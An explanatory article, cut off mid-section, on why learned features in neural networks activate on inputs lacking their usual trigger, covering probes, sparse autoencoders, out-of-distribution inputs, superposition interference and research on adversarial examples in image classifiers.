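# How learned features in neural networks respond to unusual inputs that resemble their usual triggers

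## Features, their usual triggers and unusual inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. During training, it learns to represent properties of its inputs, such as fur, a curved edge or the topic of bridges. Researchers call these properties features. They mostly name a feature after its usual trigger, the thing that normally makes it active on inputs like those in training. The name implies that the trigger is present whenever the feature is active. But an unusual input can activate the feature without containing the trigger, especially if it resembles the trigger in whatever respect the network measures.

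Suppose an image network has a feature that activates for pictures of horses, and someone gives it a photograph of a cow at night. The dark hides the markings on the cow's coat but not the outline of a large four-legged animal, and the horse feature activates. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* presents this case to interpretability researchers. The case comes from philosophy, where Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* describes a person who mistakes a "deceptively horsey looking cow" for a horse. Philosophers disagree about what makes this an error, since one could also say that the inner state means "horse or cow at night" and is correct.

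A false activation occurs when a feature activates without its usual trigger, whether or not the network is at fault. A mimic is an input that causes a false activation. A false activation is a misrepresentation only if it counts as the network's own error under some stated standard.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property in the world (being a dog's head) and for the part of the network that carries the property (a unit or a direction). Philosophers call the property the content and the carrier the vehicle. In a false activation, the vehicle is active but the content is absent from the image.

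### From activation to readout

An activation is the number or vector that a unit, layer or feature produces for a given input. A layer with 4,000 units produces 4,000 numbers for each photograph, which can be treated as a point in 4,000-dimensional space. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. A feature in a language model can therefore be active at one token and inactive at the next.

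Within such a space a feature usually corresponds to a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it doesn't hold for everything: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Where it does hold, reading out a feature takes three steps. Project the activation vector x on the feature's direction d, add a constant b (the bias), and replace anything below zero with zero:

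f(x) = max(0, d · x + b)

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) read out features this way from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The bias is often negative, and then it sets a threshold that the projection must exceed to activate the feature.

We can illustrate the horse feature with three made-up dimensions. The first measures how horse-like the outline is, the second how strongly the coat is marked, and the third how dark the scene is. In real networks, though, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Let d = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and b = −2.

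| Input | Activation x | d · x | d · x + b | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | (5, 1, 0) | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cow by day | (4, 5, 0) | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Cow at night | (4, 1, 6) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

By day, the cow's markings lower the readout and keep it at zero. At night, the markings don't show in the image, so the second number drops from 5 to 1 and the feature becomes active. The 6 for darkness is a large sign that the input is unusual, but it doesn't affect the readout because the direction gives it a weight of zero.

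A threshold high enough to reject the cow, whose readout is 0.6, could still accept the horse, whose readout is 1.4. But it would also reject a horse half hidden by a fence, with activation (4, 1, 0), which has the same projection as the cow, 2.6, and so the same readout. No choice of bias can accept this horse and reject the cow, so separating them requires information other than the feature's own readout.

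### The probe and the sparse autoencoder

A network learns these directions during training, so researchers have to find them afterward. They mainly use two tools, each of which is itself a small trained model that can make its own kinds of errors.

A probe is a classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from another network's activations, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. To build one for horses, a researcher collects photographs, labels each "horse" or "no horse", runs them through the network and records the activation vectors. The researcher then fits a direction and a bias that separate the two groups. A linear probe is the same kind of weighted sum as above, but its direction comes from fitting the probe, which can use anything in the activations that goes along with the labels. If all the labelled horses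 stand on grass, much of the direction may represent grass.

Even when a probe has found a representation of horses themselves, the network's later layers may ignore it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the general point that decoding information from a layer does not establish that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image networks that count objects, reports that part of a network can also drive the output when a probe recovers little from it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

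A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ c + f₁(x) v₁ + f₂(x) v₂ + … + fₙ(x) vₙ

The SAE's first layer, the encoder, computes each fᵢ(x) with the readout formula above. Its second layer, the decoder, reconstructs x by multiplying each fᵢ(x) by that feature's vector vᵢ and adding the results to a constant c. Training penalizes the difference between x and its reconstruction. It also penalizes total feature activation, so that the SAE leaves most features at zero for any given token. Each feature has two directions, one in the encoder that detects it and one in the decoder that helps reconstruct x. Templeton and colleagues call the decoder direction the feature direction. Their largest SAE has about 34 million features, read from the residual stream halfway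 through the model, and on average fewer than 300 are active on a token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives one possible description of the activations, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against taking it to reveal "the" unique set of features. The features also depend on the texts used to train the SAE, as Sharkey and colleagues note. The sum of the features only approximates the activations. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, the reconstruction accounts for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, and no feature captures the rest.

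Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and asking what they share. Sharkey and colleagues object that readers project their own concepts onto these inputs, and that the same direction can seem to mean different things depending on which data set the examples come from. The method also misses mimics, because the strongest activations come from the clearest triggers. A cow that activates a feature at 0.6 will not appear in a list of horses that activate it at 1.4, so the label "horse" will seem to have no exceptions.

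Templeton and colleagues trust a feature's label only if it meets two criteria. The first is specificity, which means that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. To measure this, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade texts that activate the feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The second is that changing the feature's activation should change the model's behaviour in the way one would expect from the label.

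That second test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations directly and observes the effect. The researcher can remove a feature (ablation), add one (steering), or copy an activation from one run of the network into another (patching). As an example of patching, Sharkey and colleagues describe inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For the cow photograph, one could ablate the horse direction and check whether the network still captions the photograph as a horse. If the caption changes, the network was using that direction for that photograph, but the experiment doesn't settle whether "horse" is the right name for the direction.

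### Ways for an input to be unusual

Whether an input is unusual depends on the training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, like another daylight photograph from the same farms, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source, like an X-ray given to the farm network. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives essentially this definition.

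Inputs can differ from the training data in content, when they belong to categories absent from that data (semantic shift), or in style, when they show familiar categories in a new way (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle that a system has no category for, and covariate shift with a system deployed at night.

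People also sort OOD data by distance from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near OOD data as differing from the training data only in content, and far OOD data as also differing noticeably in style. For a network trained on daylight photographs of horses and cows, daylight photographs of donkeys would be near OOD and pencil sketches of submarines would be far OOD. Near OOD data are harder to detect because they have so much in common with the training data.

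The cow at night doesn't fit this scheme well. If the network saw cows in training, only the style has changed, and *COOkeD* follows the convention of counting such inputs as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to handle them. A detector built to this convention may be correct to accept the photograph, even though the horse feature is active and no horse is there. If the network saw no cows in training, both content and style have changed, and the photograph counts as far OOD, which is supposed to be easy to detect, but it still activates the horse feature. "Near" and "far" describe how whole data sets differ, whereas an input is a mimic if it is close to the feature's usual triggers along one direction inside the network, even if it is very far from them in every other direction.

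An input can be in-distribution for a network but out-of-distribution for a probe applied to it, because the two may have been trained on different data. For example, computer code is out-of-distribution for a probe fitted on news articles, even if the language model's training data included plenty of code.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a network misreads it while a person does not. For example, a picture of a cow in daylight, with pixel changes too small to see, might activate the horse feature. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, classifies adversarial examples as changes of style, along with new artistic styles and new domains, but they need a much smaller change in activation. In the example above, nightfall moves the cow's activation from (4, 5, 0) to (4, 1, 6), a distance of about 7.2, and raises the projection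 by 2.4. Most of that movement reflects darkness, which does not affect the readout. Since d has length 1, a shift of 2.4 straight along d would raise the projection by the same amount. An attacker controls only the pixels, but can search for a pixel change that pushes the activation in that direction.

Researchers usually compare detectors of unusual inputs by their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unusual input a higher score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If a detector gives two night photographs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary photographs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a night photograph with an ordinary one. The night photograph scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

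The measure averages over all the positives in a test, so a high score can hide poor performance on mimics. For example, the positives might be 95 images of random static and 5 of cows at night. A detector that ranks all the static above every ordinary photograph, but does no better than chance on the cows, still scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

### Where a false activation comes from

If the horse feature has a value of 0.6 on a picture with no horse, another feature may be contributing to that value. Networks seem to store more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions must overlap. A strongly active "barn" feature can therefore add to the projection onto the "horse" direction.

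Alternatively, the readout may be clean, and the feature may track a cue that accompanied horses in training. If nearly every large animal without visible markings in the training photographs was a horse, then training did little to make the network separate "horse" from "large animal without visible markings". The two descriptions fit nearly the same training photographs, but they can diverge on photographs taken after dark, when other large animals' markings are hard to see.

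Alternatively, the network may have no such fault, and the error may be in the instrument used to find the feature or in the feature's label. A commenter on the dialogue about the cow gives the example of an SAE feature for cats that also activates for raccoons. The network's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, but it is equally possible that the detector tells the two animals apart and the SAE's training objective produced a feature that doesn't. Even if the instrument works, the label can be wrong, for example if the person who wrote "horse" had looked at only twenty photographs, all taken in daylight.

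The readout is 0.6 in all these cases, so researchers need other tests to distinguish them. If another feature is leaking into the readout, this should show up in the angle between the two features' directions. If the feature is responding to a substitute cue, it should still respond to pictures that keep the cue but remove the animal. To test whether the network uses the measured direction at all, a researcher can change the activation along it and check whether anything later in the network changes.

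## False activations from overlapping feature directions

A layer with 512 dimensions has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, and many networks need more. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from a layer 512 numbers wide. Llama 3 8B, a language model, turns 4,096 numbers per token into scores for more than 128,000 possible next tokens. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures to show how common the shortage is. When a layer has too few dimensions, some directions have to overlap, and an active feature then changes the readouts of absent features.

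Researchers had long suspected that networks pack in extra features this way, which they call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained each network to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions than the list had entries, then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on the features' sparsity, or how rarely each one occurred. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

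A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. The definition concerns directions, not single units. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own unit, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, though, and neither feature affects the other's readout. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

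In a wide layer the overlaps can be small, but they can't all be zero. If n features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))). For 10,000 features in 400 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.049.

### How one feature leaks into another's readout

Write the activation vector x as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

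x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

To read out feature j, project x on vⱼ. Since vⱼ has length 1, its product with itself is 1, and the projection splits into two parts:

vⱼ · x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The first part is the feature's own strength. The sum is the interference: every other feature contributes its strength times its overlap with j. Adding the bias and the cutoff at zero gives the readout:

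fⱼ(x) = max(0, aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ) + b)

Interference causes a false activation when aⱼ is zero and the sum is still large enough to outweigh the negative bias.

This derivation assumes that the readout uses the feature's own direction, but a probe or an SAE encoder may use a somewhat different one. Shi and colleagues give the general form, in which interference comes from overlaps between the readout direction and the other features' directions, and any part of x that belongs to no feature adds a further term. A badly fitted probe can therefore itself cause interference from a feature at right angles to the one it is meant to detect.

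On ordinary inputs the sum stays small because most of the aᵢ are zero. Elhage and colleagues worked out from the training loss that training also arranges the directions and biases to suit such inputs. When an input has a single active feature i, every other feature should read zero, and the loss grows with the square of any readout above that. If vⱼ · vᵢ is negative, the cutoff removes the interference, so the loss doesn't grow. If the overlap is slightly positive, a small negative bias has the same effect. This explains why the toy networks first put features in opposite pairs, and why they learned negative biases once they had too many features for that.

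### A worked example

Suppose the target feature is absent and every active feature has strength 1. Each other feature overlaps with the target by either +0.05 or −0.05, and the bias is −0.5.

| Active features | Projection | After the bias | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other feature, positive overlap | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Twenty others, all with positive overlap | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twenty others, 12 positive and 8 negative | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
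| The target alone, for comparison | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Twenty features that push the same way produce the same readout as the target alone. The readout rises above zero only if at least 16 of the 20 overlaps are positive, and the chance of that is about 0.6 percent if their signs are random.

A 0.6 percent chance of false activation is small for one target, but if a layer had 10,000 features with that chance, about 60 would activate falsely on such an input. Lowering the bias to −0.7 would reduce this to about two, but would also suppress every genuine activation of 0.7 or less. Overlapping directions work only if ordinary inputs rarely have this many features active at once, or if most of those features are weak. The strength of the active features matters as much as their number. A single feature of strength 12 with an overlap of 0.05 would add 0.6, which is enough to activate the target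 by itself.

A false activation destroys more information in a narrow layer than in a wide one. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so a bias of −0.35 silences one neighbour of strength 1. But if both neighbours of a feature are active at that strength, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. That feature would produce the same vector alone at strength 0.62, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. In a wide layer, twenty active features that are nearly at right angles to one another have a sum of length about 4.5, of which only 1.0 lies along the target's direction. This activation is quite unlike that of a genuine trigger, but the readout measures only the component along the target's direction and so does not register the difference.

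None of the twenty features has to look like the target to a person. The cow at night in the earlier example shares an outline with a horse, but a mimic that works through interference could contain a barn, a fence, a patch of snow and 17 other things whose only similarity is that their feature directions overlap with "horse" with the same sign.

### Why small changes can add up

An attacker can falsely activate a feature without activating any others at full strength. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights that connect the input features to one reconstructed feature. Without superposition, these weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only a change in the feature itself can alter its readout. With superposition, they are something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so the attacker can change every feature slightly, each in the direction that raises the target's readout.

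An attack that can change the feature values by a fixed total length moves the projection onto a target feature's direction furthest by changing each feature in proportion to its overlap with that direction. The projection then moves by the length of the change times the length of the list of overlaps, which includes the target's overlap of 1 with itself. With 10,000 features and overlaps of 0.05, this list has length √(1 + 9,999 × 0.0025), or about 5.1. The attack therefore moves the projection about five times as far as it could without overlap, while changing each of the other features by only about 1 percent of the total length.

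Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable their toy networks were to adversarial changes of up to a tenth of the average length of an input vector. They calculated the attacks from the weights because gradient searches often failed. On very sparse inputs, the ReLU cutoff held almost every output at zero, so small changes had no effect that a search could follow. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times its earlier level, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. The researchers were "hesitant to speculate" about how far these results apply to real networks, and noted that there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

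### Predicting an attack from the directions

Stevinson and colleagues wanted to know whether the arrangement of feature directions determines which attacks succeed. They designed a task whose right answer can always be recomputed from the input. Each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then outputs a class. It is correct more than 95 percent of the time. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing which block has the largest sum.

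Their Proposition 1 gives the best attack for moving an input from class s toward class t. Let E be the matrix that turns an input into an activation, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions along which the network reads the two scores. Changing the input by δ moves the activation by Eδ, so the lead of t over s grows by (wₜ − wₛ) · Eδ. For a δ of given length, this is largest when

δ is proportional to Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

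In the trained networks, the numbers in a class's block enter the activation along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read that class's score. The attack therefore changes the block for any class c in proportion to w_c · (wₜ − wₛ), which is the overlap of w_c with wₜ minus its overlap with wₛ.

An example from the paper shows how an attack can affect a third class that is neither the source nor the target. The source direction is (1, 0) and the target direction is (0, 1), so the difference is (−1, 1). If the third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with the difference is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for it. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41. The best attack then changes the evidence for the third class more than the evidence for the source or the target, whose dot products are −1 and 1. This change would seem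 arbitrary to someone looking only at the input.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with real attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping the total change under a limit. The cosine similarity between the predicted and PGD attacks, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions, it was 0.

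This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. The formula holds for any linear network of this form, with or without overlap, so a close match mostly confirms that the search finds the best attack. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Changing the overlap gives stronger evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With those directions, the network prefers another class only if that class has the larger sum, which also changes the right answer. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

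They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The trend is steep, but the table is less clear evidence than the 1,000 failed attacks. With five classes in five dimensions, there should be no overlap to exploit, yet robust accuracy is only 92 percent. The other 8 percent may include inputs that the network got wrong before any attack. Adding classes also tends to bring the two largest sums closer together, which could make answers easier to flip even without more overlap.

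### Why one attack can fool several networks

Overlap between feature directions may explain why attacks that fool one network often fool others trained separately. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks should therefore share attacks to the extent that their overlaps match, even if their activations look nothing alike.

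Stevinson and colleagues controlled which inputs occurred together in training and measured how often an attack made for one network fooled another. When inputs were independent, networks that started from different random weights learned different arrangements of feature directions, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes came in linked pairs, 33 percent transferred. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours tending to be active together, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

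If the same holds outside toy networks, an input that falsely activates a feature through interference may do so in other networks trained on similar data. Comparing the feature across two such networks could therefore fail to expose the error.

### Tests on image classifiers

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one entry per class. The first contains the change in each class's score caused by the altered pixels. The second contains the products w_c · (wₜ − wₛ), which depend only on the final weights. They excluded the source and target classes because an attack changes those two scores by design.

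On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation between the lists fell from 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50, a different kind of image network, even though its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 94 percent, so the trend isn't just a result of narrow layers making a network worse at its task.

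However, part of the correlation would appear whatever happened in the earlier layers. The network computes all its scores from the same activation, so a small attack affects them only through the direction in which it moves that activation. With only two dimensions, a move that favours "car" over "truck" is likely to lie fairly close to the difference between the directions for the two classes, so the two lists would agree to some extent.

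Another result from the same networks limits how much overlap in the last layer can explain. Widening that layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 58 to 89 percent, and on photographs with blur, noise or weather effects from 50 to 77 percent. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is more than a general lack of capacity. It also shows that giving the classes enough room to lie at right angles did little to protect the network. The remaining weakness must have another source, perhaps overlap in earlier layers, which they did not measure, or a cause unrelated to overlap.

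Feature directions can also overlap without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, leads networks to use fewer of their dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay in a network 384 dimensions wide, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 percent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

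### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Using the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they tested how changing superposition affects robustness to adversarial examples and how changing robustness affects superposition.

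Gorton and Lewis first varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, since sparser features lead a network to store more of them. Vulnerability to attack increased with the number of features per dimension, except over a range where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs, where it dropped. The drop fits the derivation above, because the cutoff removes negative interference. Sparsity changes the data as well as the network, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, and so hide part of the effect.

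Gorton and Lewis then made the networks more robust through adversarial training, which uses a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This left the networks with fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average interference was about twice as large without this training. Their explanation is that ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the training data, while adversarial training has to keep it low in the worst case. But the adversarially trained networks often withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

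Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that adversarial training makes toy networks drop their non-robust features, the ones that small changes easily disrupt, which leaves fewer features to store. The lower superposition in robust networks could therefore be a by-product of robustness, and it doesn't by itself show that superposition made other networks vulnerable.

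In a real network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test how superposition changes with robustness, but not the reverse, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, because nobody knows the full set of features in such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a proxy. An SAE with a fixed number of active features should do worse when the network packs in more features and they interfere more. The error fell as robustness increased.

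They say they know of no other change in the network that would lower the error, but a loss of detail could also do so. If robust training leads a network to represent less detail in each image, a few SAE features would capture more of what remains, whether or not the directions overlap less. Shi and colleagues also point to untested confounds in this proxy.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active SAE features. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked by PGD activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many features at once. A simpler, single-step attack raised the count only to 128. Attacked images are also out-of-distribution for an SAE trained on ordinary ones, so some of the extra features may be false activations of the SAE.

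*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result for the same kind of network. It also used SAEs, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activation spreads across the dictionary. The estimate is 1 if all activity falls on one feature and 50 if it spreads evenly over 50. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the estimate by up to half in early layers and raised it up to fourfold in late ones, although the researchers had expected it to fall everywhere. Across smaller networks, the estimate tended to rise when the task was easy and the network had plenty of capacity, and to fall when the task was hard and the network had little.

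So a network can become more robust while this estimate of its superposition goes up. That contradicts the simplest form of the theory, in which robustness requires less superposition, but it doesn't refute the mechanism, because an estimated count of features doesn't measure the angles between them. A network could add features in directions that hardly affect the readouts an attacker wants to change. Bereska and colleagues warn that their measure depends on the quality of the SAE and is safer for comparing networks than for counting features. Neither group measured the overlaps in ResNet18 that the theory is about.

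### What remains untested

The toy experiments show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and that in a network with ample capacity this may not be superposition. Measuring how much of a large network's vulnerability is due to superposition would require reducing the overlap between features without changing the data, the accuracy or the set of features. Nobody yet has a way to do this. Widening a layer adds capacity, using sparser data changes the task, and adversarial training changes which features the network learns.

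*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that making feature directions in language models more nearly orthogonal lets researchers change one feature with less effect on others. The paper leaves open whether this also reduces superposition or protects a model against attack.

All of these experiments with trained networks used deliberately altered inputs, so their results may not carry over to mimics that arise by accident. An attacker can search for a combination of features that ordinary data never contain. An unaltered photograph would activate a feature through interference only if it happened to contain that kind of combination, or one very strong feature that happened to overlap with the target. To show that this had happened, a researcher would have to find the features responsible, ablate them one at a time, and check that the target's projection changes each time by the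 ablated feature's strength times its overlap with the target. Together, these changes should account for the false activation. If the target stays active after all of those features are ablated, the network is probably responding to something else in the photograph.

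## Image features that respond to cues instead of the object

A feature can activate falsely even when no other feature leaks into its readout, because it may track a cue instead of the object. Training an image classifier rewards correct labels, so the network can learn to use anything in the picture that helps predict them. If most photographs of frogs have green backgrounds, a network can learn to use green as a sign of "frog", and it may then label a horse on grass as a frog. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use a similar example in *Discussion and Author Responses* to show how a network picks up a cue.

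In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that image networks use cues that people can't see, as well as visible ones like a green background, and that adversarial examples exist partly because of these invisible cues. Other researchers have since repeated the paper's two main experiments, found limits to one, and disagreed about what the other means.

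### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, whether or not a particular network computes it. For two classes, let y be +1 for horses and −1 for cows, and scale f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

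It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the correct label on average, but an attacker can make that correlation negative by altering the input, so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each photograph, a clear one of the animal's outline and a faint one of its coat texture. Both follow a normal distribution within each class, and an attacker may change a measurement by 0.2. The numbers are made up.

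| | Outline | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average for horses and for cows | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy if used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.89 |

Texture is the more useful feature, but a small change in it can change the classification. The best classifier for such data weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for outline and 40 for texture. An average horse scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and a positive score means "horse". Lowering the outline measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the texture measurement by 0.2 reduces it to −3. Ignoring texture would prevent this but reduce accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

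Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general version of this case and prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that suits the data. The example has two measurements and two dimensions, so no feature directions need to overlap, which shows that a classifier can be vulnerable without superposition.

"Robust" here always means robust to a stated set of changes, usually very small ones. The outline feature withstands a change of 0.2, but a cow at night can still activate it. So a robust feature can have mimics that differ from ordinary images by more than the attacker's limit.

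Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of non-robust features is too easy to satisfy. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data and differs only elsewhere, so every data set contains non-robust features under this definition. The objection seems right about the definition, but experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn fragile features that carry information of their own.

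### Removing the fragile features from the data

The first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network becomes robust if its training data contain only robust features. They used CIFAR-10 and built the new data set in four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
2. For each training photograph, pick another one at random as a starting point.
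3. Adjust the pixels of the starting photograph until the robust network's activations, in the layer just before its output, are close to those for the original photograph.
4. Give the result the original photograph's label.

The starting photograph is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it shouldn't help a network predict the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set of images using the activations of an ordinary network. The attacks in the table may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25 or 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

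| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5 to 48.2 percent, which is good evidence that the data contribute to the vulnerability. But the new network is still far less robust to attack than the adversarially trained one it came from.

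In later tests, that gap looked larger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacked networks trained on such sets with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and found accuracies as low as about 12 percent. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel. With the limit at 3/255 of the pixel range, the network trained on the robust set was correct on 42.2 percent of images. At 8/255, it was correct on 2 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for the adversarially trained network.

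Crawford and colleagues suspected that the new network had found fragile features in the supposedly robust images. To check, they used the same procedure to build another data set, this time matching the new network's activations. If that network relied on robust features, the resulting images should look like the photographs whose activations they match. They mostly looked like the random photographs they started from, as happens with an ordinary network. A data set therefore doesn't determine which features a network will learn from it, even when the images come from a robust network.

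### Learning from photographs that look mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then used it to alter each training photograph slightly so that the network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They labelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the resulting set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a second network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

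The researchers assigned the wrong class in two ways. In the random version, each photograph gets a random class, so what people see in the picture barely predicts the label. In the fixed version, each photograph gets the class that follows its true class in a list, so what people see predicts the label during training but predicts the wrong class at test time.

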